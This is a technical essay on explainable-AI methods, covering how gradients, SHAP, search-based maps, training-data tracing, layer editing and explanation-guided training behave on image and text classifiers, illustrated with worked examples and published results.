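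The theorem does not apply to gradients, because they depend only on the model's behaviour right around the input, and changing the model elsewhere does not affect them. By definition, a gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change in the input, but that change may have to be very small. At x = 0.4 the parabola x² − x has a slope of −0.2, so a tiny increase in x lowers the output. Increasing x to 1.2 raises the output from −0.24 to 0.24. An applicant asking about a 20 per cent rise in income would need to know whether that rise was small enough for the gradient to be a reliable guide.

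Linear models also avoid this problem, because their output changes at a constant rate as a feature changes. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight wⱼ and adds up the results, so a feature's attribution is wⱼ times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline average. Dividing the attribution by that difference gives the weight, which determines how the model responds to a change of any size in that feature.

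A correct account of a linear model can mislead someone who is looking for shortcuts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and several other methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose a laboratory instrument reports the true value plus an error, and a second sensor records the error alone. The best prediction is the first reading minus the second. The second reading on its own gives no information about the true value, but subtracting it removes the error, so its weight of −1 is correct. An inspector who saw a large score on a variable unrelated to the target might take it for a shortcut, remove it and make the model worse. The attribution is faithful here, and the mistake is assuming that a useful feature must be related to the target.

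### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then running the model on altered inputs to answer it. In the example above, two runs per model are enough. When x goes from 1 to 1.01, the parabola's output rises from 0 to 0.0101 and the line's falls from 0 to −0.0075.

The number of queries needed depends on the question. For ten features that may all vary together, the researchers estimate about 20,000 queries, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features. The method is therefore practical for a small table but not for the pixels of a photograph. A question about one named feature takes far fewer queries. Testing fifty other values of the applicant's income, with everything else held fixed, takes 51 runs, including one for the original value. The tests that confirmed the copyright tag and the side markers on chest X-rays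 were direct queries of this kind.

Querying also has weaknesses. Someone has to know what to alter, and the altered input may be unrealistic, such as a high income with no employer. A finite number of queries can also miss a change in the output that occurs only within a narrow range between two tested values. If the model could do anything between those values, the queries prove nothing about the values that weren't tested. In practice, people assume that the output doesn't jump about between neighbouring values, and their conclusions depend heavily on this assumption.

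### What the user already knows about the model

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) represent that kind of background knowledge as a class of functions that the user considers possible. The model's prediction for an input rules out every function that gives a different output for that input, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict on a random sample of other inputs further than the prediction alone does.

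| Method | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose slopes are limited and can't change too quickly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree up to a fixed depth |

The result for gradients is consistent with gradients being accurate for tiny changes. A random sample almost never contains an input that close to the original, and a function can have the reported slope at one point but behave in any way a short distance away. To prevent this, the slopes must change slowly as well as be limited in size.

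For SHAP, the proof relies on the scores depending only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. A deep enough tree can put each of the other sampled inputs in its own tiny region, away from all the inputs that share a value, and predict anything there without changing the scores. The outputs in this proof stay between −1 and 1, so the problem can occur without extreme outputs.

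Collecting explanations for more inputs doesn't help either, because the same proofs hold for any finite number of inputs. This is a problem for the common practice of averaging SHAP values over many inputs to learn about the model as a whole.

The standard is strict, however, because it credits an explanation only with what it rules out with certainty. A tree with thousands of tiny compartments counts as much as one that training would plausibly produce. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments for later work. They also accept that explanations are still useful as heuristics, for instance in debugging. Their results cover tabular data, not images or text.

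They recommend reporting information about the model's complexity with the explanation. A SHAP score for a tree known to have only four levels can support conclusions that the same score for an unknown model can't.

### When retraining changes the ranking

Another impossibility result concerns features that carry nearly the same information, such as two noisy measurements of a person's height. A model can rely on either measurement and be equally accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under these conditions no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here, unlike earlier, "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features.

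The core of the proof is four lines long. If one trained model relies more on the first measurement and an equally good one relies more on the second, a faithful ranking must differ between the two models. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one of them, and one that ties the two measurements is not complete. The full work contains 305 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

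If retraining a model changes its most important feature, the new ranking may still describe the new model correctly, and neither model is necessarily faulty. A ranking from one training run is therefore poor evidence about which feature matters in the world.

### The dispute over Shapley values

The theorems so far leave open whether Shapley values are a sensible definition of importance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that they are not, even when calculated exactly. The paper uses a standard from logic, based on the smallest sets of features that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

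*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of two decision trees that predict how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. Both trees predict one activity for every honours student. For other students they predict none, except for those studying arts, where the numbers depend on whether the student comes from a city. The article considers an honours student from a city who studies science. Both trees predict one activity for her, and only her honours status matters to that prediction.

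| | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for other arts students, not from a city | 4 | 2 |
| Prediction for other arts students, from a city | 7 | 3 |
| SHAP score for honours status | 0 | 0.28 |
| SHAP score for coming from a city | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| SHAP score for field of study | −0.50 | −0.22 |

In the first tree, the only feature that matters gets a score of zero. The scores differ between the trees because of predictions for arts students without honours, who have little to do with her. The bending proof also relied on attributions depending on how a model behaves far from the input. It changed that behaviour to give the same attribution to models that behave differently, while here such changes give different attributions to models that treat her the same way.

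*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a smaller example that makes the zero easier to understand. A model has two features that are each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. The input is (1,1), and the average output over all four combinations is 0.75. Fixing the first feature at 1 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if the second has not been fixed, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if the second is already fixed at 1. The two effects cancel, so the first feature scores 0, and the second gets all of the 0.25 difference between the output for this input and the average.

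The arithmetic is correct, and the scores add up as they should. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it is zero for a relevant feature or nonzero for an irrelevant one, and Shapley values are not guaranteed to avoid that. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, but few users have a preference among axioms. Someone who reads a zero as "this feature made no difference" will be wrong about the student, and would look in the wrong places for a way to change the prediction.

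The examples are tiny and were chosen to be awkward, so it matters how common such problems are. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no variables. None showed the complete reversal seen in the first tree, where every relevant feature gets a score of zero and every irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. More than 99 per cent showed at least one of the milder problems on their list. Later examples include continuous models, so the problem is not limited to decision trees with a few whole-number outputs. It is still unclear how often it changes a practical conclusion about a large network.

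Defenders of SHAP often point to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence based on its "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. That is certainly true of citations, but a discovery confirmed by later experiments would be evidence that SHAP had given useful guidance.

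The critics keep Shapley's formula but change the value assigned to a set of features. A set gets a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-feature example, the first feature guarantees the output on its own and the second adds nothing, so their corrected scores are 1 and 0.

Their software, nuSHAP, estimates these scores. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on ten tables and a collection of handwritten digits, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and concentrates on the top five features. When they ranked SHAP's scores by their signed values, the average agreement ranged from 0.84 for a small table of iris flowers to 0.0 for the digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong for the smaller tables, although some overlap is hard to avoid on the iris table because it has only four features.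 The comparison also doesn't show which tool is better, since a low score means only that two definitions of importance give different rankings.

The corrected scores are also impractical to compute exactly for a complex network, because proving that a set of features guarantees a prediction means considering every possible value of all the other features. For these networks, nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs, such as the training data, so a feature with a score of zero may still change the prediction on an input outside the sample.

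## Tracing a single wrong prediction to its cause

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a sheep "cow", and someone who knows the label is wrong wants to find out why. The cause can lie in at least four places, and an attribution over the photograph can reveal causes in only some of them.

| Source of the error | Example | Can an attribution over the input reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading evidence in the input | Part of a cow is visible behind the sheep | Yes, best by comparing the two classes |
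| Missing evidence | The network recognises sheep by a mark that this photograph lacks | Only with a baseline that contains the mark |
| Bad training labels | Someone labelled training photographs of sheep "cow" | No |
| A faulty component | One layer responds wrongly to a certain pattern | It may show the pattern, but not the layer |

One error can have several sources. Suppose a network fails to recognise a sheep because the animal lacks a mark that the network relies on. The network learned to rely on the mark from its training data, so the error also suggests a fault in the data.

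### Wrong class, true class or the difference

An analyst first has to choose which output to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues built a classifier that called a husky in snow a wolf, and a simplified version of that mistake shows why the choice matters. The example uses invented numbers, and the contributions add up to each class score.

| Feature | Contribution to "wolf" | Contribution to "husky" | Difference |
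|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Snow | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue eyes | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Class score | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

The map for the wrong class ranks fur first. But fur supports both classes equally, so hiding it leaves scores of 1.5 for "wolf" and 1 for "husky", and the prediction is still wrong. Hiding the snow gives 2.5 for "wolf" and 4 for "husky", which corrects the prediction. Only the difference map ranks the snow first. The map for the true class shows whether the network had any evidence for "husky". Here the fur and the eyes provided some, but the snow outweighed it.

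With gradients, Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, the analyst can subtract one map from the other because these methods are linear. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the analyst has to subtract before that step.

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies the same idea to visual concepts that software extracts from a network. It separates shared, one-sided and directly contrastive effects. In the husky example, fur has a shared effect, snow affects only one class's score, and blue eyes raise one score while lowering the other. On pairs of ImageNet classes, the method revealed behaviour that single-class importance scores had missed.

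Another option is to compare the network's maps before and after a correction. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) generates a version of the case that the network classifies correctly, then subtracts the new map from the old one. A region whose attribution falls from 0.8 to 0.3 scores 0.5 as support for the wrong class. Reversing the subtraction shows which regions gained weight for the true class. The method's name for regions that lose attribution, "invariant features", is confusing because an unchanged region scores zero.

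The explanation can also be a phrase. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, rate a phrase by how fast the class score rises as the network's representation of the picture moves towards that phrase. For a picture that a network had labelled a brambling, a kind of finch, their method produced "orange mottled plumage". Two earlier methods produced phrases such as "birdseed", which would fit many other birds. An analyst can compute the same rating for a wrongly predicted class. However, the candidate phrases come from language models that are given the predicted class, and the method can't identify a cause that none of the phrases describes.

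### Searching for a region that restores the right answer

Hiding one feature was enough for the husky, but the parts of a real photograph interact. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a set of features where changing all of them is enough to change the prediction, but changing only some of them is not. A picture cut into 49 patches has about 563 trillion subsets of patches, far too many to try.

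Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, build up a set one patch at a time instead. They look for a small region that makes the network answer correctly when the rest of the picture is hidden, which amounts to removing everything that interferes. Their main example is CLIP, which picks the class name whose representation is most similar to that of the picture. A set of patches S gets the score

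F(S) = 20·A + 5·B + 0.05·C + 0.01·D

A is the similarity to the true class when only S is visible, and B is one minus the similarity when only S is hidden. C is higher when the network's output is more certain, and D when the patches differ more from one another. The weights make A and B count most. The search goes as follows:

1. Cut the picture into 49 patches of similar pixels and hide them all.
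2. Try adding each unused patch to the visible ones, and put the patch with the highest F next in the ranking.
3. Take the eight patches that did worst in this trial. Find the one that gives the lowest F together with the patches already at the bottom of the ranking, and place it just above them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every patch has a place.
5. Reveal the patches in order until the true class overtakes the wrong one.

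The region visible at that point is the explanation. It isn't guaranteed to be the smallest possible one, because the search never revisits a patch. The search needs up to 1,660 runs of the network and takes about nine seconds per picture for CLIP on one graphics card, compared with a tenth of a second for a gradient map.

The usual measure of such a ranking is the insertion score, the average confidence in a class as the patches are revealed in ranked order. Suppose the network gives the true class a confidence of 0.2 on the whole picture. Revealing four equal patches takes the confidence from 0 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and finally 0.2, so the area under the curve is 0.50. A ranking that starts with the misleading patches might give 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, for a score of 0.10. The deletion score is computed by hiding the top-ranked patches first, so lower is better.

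*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, applied both tests to 2,000 ImageNet pictures that a version of CLIP had misclassified. Its method is a faster form of the search that scores all remaining patches only at the start of each phase and then rechecks just the promising ones. This cuts the number of runs from about 1,750 to just over 1,000. In the table, RISE hides random parts of the picture thousands of times, and Grad-ECLIP is a gradient method designed for CLIP.

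| Method | Wrong class, insertion | Wrong class, deletion | True class, insertion | True class, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| RISE | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Full greedy search | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| PhaseWin | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

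In the first two rows, the deletion score for the wrong class is higher than the insertion score with both methods, so an analyst would have done slightly better by reversing the maps' rankings. This is because hiding the top-ranked patches first produces the same partial pictures as revealing the patches in reverse order, provided that hidden patches look the same in both tests. The deletion score is then also the insertion score of the reversed ranking. This pattern does not hold for every network. On a version of CLIP built on a convolutional network, the gradient map scored 0.19 for insertion and 0.11 for deletion.

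The search methods lead partly because they maximise nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Gu and colleagues describe the two as highly aligned. A search that tries more than a thousand partial pictures may also find one that scores well by chance. When Chen and colleagues cut pictures into 121 patches instead of 49, the highest confidence in the true class for another model, ImageBind, rose on average from 0.76 to 0.82. Running the search for a class that isn't in the picture would show how much confidence comes from the search alone.

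The results still help explain the errors. With at most a quarter of the picture visible, CLIP's highest confidence in the true class averaged 0.57, compared with 0.27 for regions chosen by RISE. So in many of these pictures the network could recognise the object, and the error depended on the rest of the image. Chen and colleagues also found that adding a patch caused a large drop in the model's response more often in misclassified pictures than in correctly classified ones, which fits this account. They describe the regions as counterfactual evidence, not as formally identified causes. That seems right, since hiding three quarters of a photograph changes much more than the misleading part.

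### A sheep without its red square

Sometimes a misclassified picture has no misleading part to hide. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of training pictures with sheep. The test pictures had no squares, and the network often labelled the sheep in them as cows. For one mislabelled sheep, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the animal, so an analyst would probably have concluded that something about the animal had caused the error.

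Suppose a network's score for "sheep" is wool + 4·square, and its score for "cow" is always 2. A training sheep with wool = 1 and a square in the corner (square = 1) scores 5. A test sheep with the same wool but no square scores 1, so the network predicts "cow". With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes 1 to the wool and 0 to the square. With the training sheep as the baseline, it attributes 0 to the wool and −4 to the square, so the empty corner would stand out. An analyst could use training pictures of sheep as baselines without already suspecting the square, but the map would also show every other difference between them and the test photograph.

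Bacha and George looked in the training pictures instead. They first measure how similar the effects of two pictures on the network's weights θ are. The loss L is the error that training tries to reduce, and its gradient gives the direction in which each picture would push the weights:

S = cos( ∇L(test picture), ∇L(training picture) )

For example, if the two gradients are (3, 4) and (4, 3), S is 24/25, or 0.96, and a training step on one picture would also help with the other. A negative S means that learning from the training picture makes the test prediction worse. After the training pictures are ranked by S, the gradient of S with respect to the pixels of a highly ranked picture gives a heatmap showing which parts of that picture link it to the test picture.

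For the mislabelled sheep, the most influential training pictures showed sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square. In another case, a network trained on ordinary photographs labelled a sheep "dog". One of the two most harmful training pictures showed a dalmatian that resembled the sheep. The other showed a dog and a sheep together, and the heatmap highlighted the dog.

These are single examples, but there is some quantitative evidence. On small photographs, Bacha and George kept the 20 per cent of a training picture's pixels that ranked highest, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the test picture fell by 0.078 on average. It rose by 0.083 when they kept random pixels instead, and fell by 0.218 when they used the whole picture.

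They also put a coloured square on a growing share of dog pictures. As the network came to rely on the square, the heatmaps of harmful training pictures focused more on it. But the test pictures were ships with the same square added, so an ordinary heatmap might have revealed it too. The evidence that the method can find a cue missing from the test picture therefore comes mainly from the sheep example.

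The method needs the training data, the true label of the test picture, and a gradient for every training picture. Each gradient has one number per weight, about 11 million for the network in the sheep experiment. Storing the gradients for a million training pictures would take roughly 45 terabytes, and without storage they would have to be recomputed for each new error. Smoothing each heatmap takes about 50 noisy copies of the training picture. To confirm the cause, someone would still have to remove the squares, retrain the network and check that it recognises the sheep.

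Ranking training pictures can also help find bad labels, which barely changed the heatmaps when Adebayo and colleagues added them deliberately. A sheep labelled "cow" pushes the weights in the wrong direction for other sheep, so it should rank among the most harmful pictures. Bacha and George also tried influence functions, which tended to return mislabelled or unusual pictures, often the same ones for many different test pictures. Such pictures explain a particular error poorly, but they could help someone clean up a dataset.

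By October 2026, researchers had extended this kind of tracing to models that answer questions about pictures. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) compares one correct answer with one wrong answer. For the wrong answer, the influential training examples centred on conspicuous objects associated with the mistake. Two cases are too few to show how often the method finds the right cause.

### Choosing which layer to repair

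After finding the cause of an error, one still has to decide where to change the network. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to choose a layer. The method needs a pair of pictures, one clean and one corrupted, for example by a logo that triggers a backdoor. Integrated Gradients, with the corrupted picture as the baseline, divides the change in output between the two pictures among the features of each layer.

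By completeness, these scores add up to the same total in every layer, so the total can't single one out. The team instead estimates how strongly the attribution in each layer lines up with a possible edit to its weights, and edits the layer with the largest value. The edit is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where W is the layer's weight matrix and k is the input that the layer receives from the corrupted picture. The team chooses the vector Λ so that the layer responds to k as it would to the clean picture. The matrix C summarises the layer's usual inputs and helps to keep its other responses unchanged. After each edit, the software checks again which layer to change, and stops when the gap between the two pictures is small enough or the network has lost too much accuracy.

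The table gives results in per cent for networks with a backdoor. Attack success is how often the network assigns a picture with the logo to the attacker's class.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.7 | 99.9 | 69.1 | 87.2 |
| Retraining one layer, 20 clean pictures | 91.6 | 13.2 | 68.4 | 21.9 |
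| Editing the last layer, 1 clean picture | 92.9 | 2.6 | 67.9 | 3.0 |
| Editing the chosen layers, 1 clean picture | 93.7 | 1.3 | 66.8 | 1.6 |
| Editing the chosen layers, 20 clean pictures | 93.6 | 0.3 | 68.8 | 0.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the editing technique, since always editing the last layer removed nearly all of the backdoor. With one clean picture on ImageNet, choosing the layer by attribution lowered attack success by another 1.4 points but also lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. The choice mattered more with a different logo, where attack success on ImageNet was 15.2 per cent after editing the last layer and 6.2 per cent after editing the layers chosen by attribution.

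To test whether the attribution identifies the right layer, the team edited the layers one at a time and recorded which edit worked best. The attribution had identified that layer in 80 per cent of cases for two types of network, with 8 and 16 layers to choose from, and in half the cases for a third type with 12. This is far better than guessing, but the test covered only about a dozen networks. The best layer to edit may not be where the fault began, either. The backdoor came from altered training pictures, and no single layer was defective before training.

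The team also repaired a naturally occurring shortcut in a network that tells benign from malignant skin lesions. The network correctly classified 87.5 per cent of benign lesions photographed with coloured patches, but only 61.5 per cent of those without. The researchers covered the patches in ten photographs with skin copied from elsewhere in the picture, and used the original and altered pairs for the edit. Afterwards, accuracy was 62.5 per cent with patches and 61.0 per cent without, so the network had stopped relying on the patches but was no better at recognising benign lesions without them.

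## Training a network until its heatmap looks right

Explanation-guided learning includes the heatmap in the training objective, whereas the repair of the skin-lesion network changed its weights directly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) reasoned in *Right for the Right Reasons* that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, making them match expert knowledge should also bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge.

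Guided training adds a second term to the usual loss, which grows when the map highlights the wrong part of the picture. For one picture, the version by Ross and colleagues is

loss = −log p(true class) + λ · Σ_d ( A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log pₖ )²

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and A_d is 1 for every pixel someone marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest. λ sets how much the second term counts. (A further term keeps the weights small, as is usual.) The penalty shrinks gradients only at the pixels marked irrelevant, because even a relevant pixel can have a small gradient when the network is sure of its answer.

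One test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training pictures right but only 55 per cent of the test pictures. Penalising gradients inside the squares raised test accuracy to about 96 per cent, the level the same network reaches on digits without squares. The researchers could mark the squares exactly because they knew where they were.

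A simpler approach, which doesn't use the map, uses the same markings to remove everything outside the object from the pictures and then trains the network on what is left.

### How a map can improve while the network stays the same

Suppose a network's score is a + 4·(3s² − 2s³), where a stands for the object and s for a tag that is either absent (0) or present (1). The slope with respect to s is 24·s·(1 − s), which is zero at both values. The gradient map therefore assigns the tag zero on every training picture, and the penalty is zero too, even though adding the tag raises the score by 4.

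Training need not produce a function like this, but something similar happened in text classifiers. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a language model to tell positive from negative film reviews, with a penalty for relying on words outside a marked set. The penalty used a map of attention in the top layer, which is the set of weights with which that layer combines information from different words. They also checked several maps that the penalty did not use. For each map, they measured the chance, in per cent, that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one.

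| Map | No guidance | Guided through top-layer attention | Attention in all layers forced to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention combined over all layers | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| DecompX, which follows each word through the whole model | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |

In the middle column, only the guided map improved much. The model apparently still used other words in its lower layers, where the penalty could not measure it. The model's average score on film reviews from another source still rose from 91.0 to 93.1, mainly because fewer training runs went badly, so the gain did not come from using the right words.

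The last column shows the results of a stricter procedure, which held the penalty below a fixed limit. This time the other maps changed too, which suggests that the model actually depended more on the marked words. But it also became a worse classifier, with its score falling from 94.4 to 91.1 on reviews like those in training and from 91.0 to 89.6 on the outside reviews.

### Clothes on photographs: the November 2026 benchmark

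Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared ways of guiding image classifiers when the shortcut is known. They pasted pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto photographs from CIFAR-10 and trained networks to name the garment. The shortcut was a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background that went with each garment, or a tint over the whole picture. It matched the garment in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the 20,000 training pictures. To test whether a network could manage without the shortcut, they lowered the match rate to 10 per cent, which is chance with ten classes.

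They trained a ResNet18, a common convolutional network, from scratch and adapted a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The four forms of guidance came from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), a method for models that answer questions about pictures.

| Guidance | What it adds to the loss | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Classification error when only the garment is visible | Training pictures |
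| Uncertainty | Distance from equal probabilities for all classes when the garment is hidden | Training pictures |
| Invariance | Share of the attribution outside the garment | Gradient map |
| Alignment | 1 minus the cosine similarity between the map and the garment's outline mask | Gradient map |

Invariance and Alignment raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. The other kind of guidance, changing the training pictures, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the maps less. Most of the accuracy gain came from Sufficiency, while Uncertainty rarely helped.

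The 14-point improvement is less impressive than it appears, because the share of attribution on the garment is essentially 1 minus the Invariance penalty, which the network was trained to reduce. Dembinsky and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being informative once people optimise it. The improvement carried over to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which also use gradients, but only weakly to LIME, SHAP and maps made by covering parts of the picture.

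The reported accuracy gains may be slightly overstated. For each setting, the main results use whichever of five values of λ did best on the test pictures with random shortcuts, and picking the best of several runs can make noise look like a small gain. This matters more for the 1.6-point gain than for the 4.8-point gain.

To see what the networks relied on, the team tested them on two sets of artificial pictures. One showed only the garment on a plain background, and the other only the shortcut. The difference in accuracy is the foreground preference:

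Φ = accuracy on the garment alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

A network that scores 70 per cent on garments and 90 per cent on shortcuts has a Φ of −20 points, the first score minus the second. If guidance changes the scores to 75 and 60, Φ rises to +15. But Φ also rises if the shortcut score falls while the network learns nothing new about garments, so readers have to check the two scores separately.

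Sufficiency shifted the networks most reliably towards using the garment, especially with the square and with strongly correlated backgrounds. Part of this shift is expected because the test shows garments against a plain background, the same kind of picture Sufficiency uses in training. Accuracy also rose on full pictures with random shortcuts, which is better evidence that the networks' behaviour changed.

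None of the methods worked as well against the tint. Removing the background leaves a tinted garment, so the shortcut is still there. A penalty on the map has the same weakness, because a network that reads the colour off the garment can have all its attribution in the right place. (Invariance and Alignment did compare somewhat better with Sufficiency here, though their gains were small.)

One ResNet18 received all four kinds of guidance while training on pictures where the square matched the garment 95 per cent of the time. Its accuracy with random shortcuts and its foreground preference both rose, and its maps moved to the garment. Yet the maps became less faithful in a deletion test, which compares removing the highest-ranked pixels first with removing the lowest-ranked first. Before guidance, the maps had correctly highlighted the square. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, guidance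 changed the maps more than it changed the network itself.

Guidance can therefore make the heatmap look right while the network still relies on the shortcut. Anyone who later inspects such a network with a gradient map will see a garment highlighted and may conclude that the shortcut is gone. A map from a different family, or a picture with the square moved to the wrong garment, would be a fairer check.

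### Better X-ray diagnoses with worse maps

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, had found a similar mismatch on medical images. They began with an artificial task, telling pictures with one cross from pictures with two. A box in the corner indicated the correct answer in training and the wrong one in testing. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and got a test AUROC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of pictures the wrong way round. On this task, better maps went with better predictions.

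They then built two tasks from real chest X-rays. In the first, networks had to recognise an enlarged heart. In the training set, 90 per cent of the sick patients came from a Spanish collection and 90 per cent of the healthy ones from an American one, and the test set reversed this. The marked region was a circle that left out the edges of the picture. In the second task, networks had to recognise pneumonia, which was correlated with whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or from the back. The test set reversed this correlation too. The marked regions were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

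The team compared ordinary training with five alternatives. One scrambled the pixels outside the marked region during training. ActDiff penalised differences between the network's internal activations for the scrambled picture and for the original. The adversarial method trained a second network to tell the two apart and trained the first to prevent this. GradMask and the penalty by Ross and colleagues both penalised gradients outside the region, with GradMask using gradients of the difference between the two class scores. The overlap in the table is the number of pixels that are both in the marked region and among the highest-valued in the Integrated Gradients map, divided by the number that meet at least one of these conditions. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

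| Training | Enlarged heart, AUROC | Enlarged heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Scrambled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had one of the two best overlaps but predicted no better than guessing. For enlarged hearts, training with scrambled backgrounds gave the best predictions, although those networks' average heatmap put more weight on the shoulders than before.

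Viviano and colleagues came to doubt that saliency maps can show that a model has overfitted, but this goes further than their results. The average map of the network with the hospital shortcut highlighted the shoulders more than that of a network trained without it, so the maps did show some sign of the problem. Overlap with the marked boxes failed as a measure of whether the shortcut had been fixed. The direction of the X-rays changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders, so part of the shortcut probably lay inside the boxes, where none of these methods would suppress it. Viviano and colleagues also mention shortcuts inside the boxes as a likely explanation, and note that their samples were small and the shifts unusually large.

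Guidance also lowered performance when there was no shortcut to remove. When pneumonia was spread evenly over both directions, ordinary training reached 0.76, ActDiff 0.60 and the scrambled background 0.50.

### When guidance does help

An improvement after guidance may be unrelated to the regions people marked. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) tested this on models that answer questions about pictures, using a benchmark where the common answers differ between training and testing. An unguided model answered 40.1 per cent of the test questions correctly, and two methods guided by human markings reached 48.2 and 49.1 per cent. But accuracy also improved when the marked regions were random, even when they changed on every pass through the training data. With the human markings, accuracy on the training questions dropped by 8 to 10 points, so the penalties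 may have worked mainly by keeping the model from memorising its training answers.

Ying and colleagues repeated the comparison with random regions for their method, which combines four kinds of guidance. This time the random regions did not produce the improvement. With human markings, the method beat the previous best by up to 4.7 points on questions from a different distribution, so the content of the markings can matter. They also found that predictions were more accurate when maps were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were only plausible. This fits the original argument by Ross and colleagues, who assumed faithful explanations.

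Poor markings may also hide some of the benefit. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) found that a common method, which matches marked regions to objects, labelled an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 were. Training on such markings teaches the model to use irrelevant objects. Many test questions also lack the visual information needed to answer them for the right reason.

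Guidance is most likely to help when the network has a strong shortcut, the shortcut lies clearly outside the marked region, and the markings are accurate. Dembinsky and colleagues saw no noteworthy gain on pictures without a shortcut and little with weak ones. Tests of "right reasons" also can't replace new data when choosing between guided models. In one such test, Ying and colleagues measured whether a model still answers correctly when only the relevant objects are visible. Scores on such tests predicted accuracy under a shift no better than ordinary accuracy did.

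### Correcting shortcuts by other routes

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting a network that has already learned a shortcut. Three draw on explanation methods, though none of them penalises a heatmap of the input:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it.
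- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction, (∇ₐf(a) · v)², where a stands for the activations in one layer and v for the direction. This is the closest relative of the Ross penalty.
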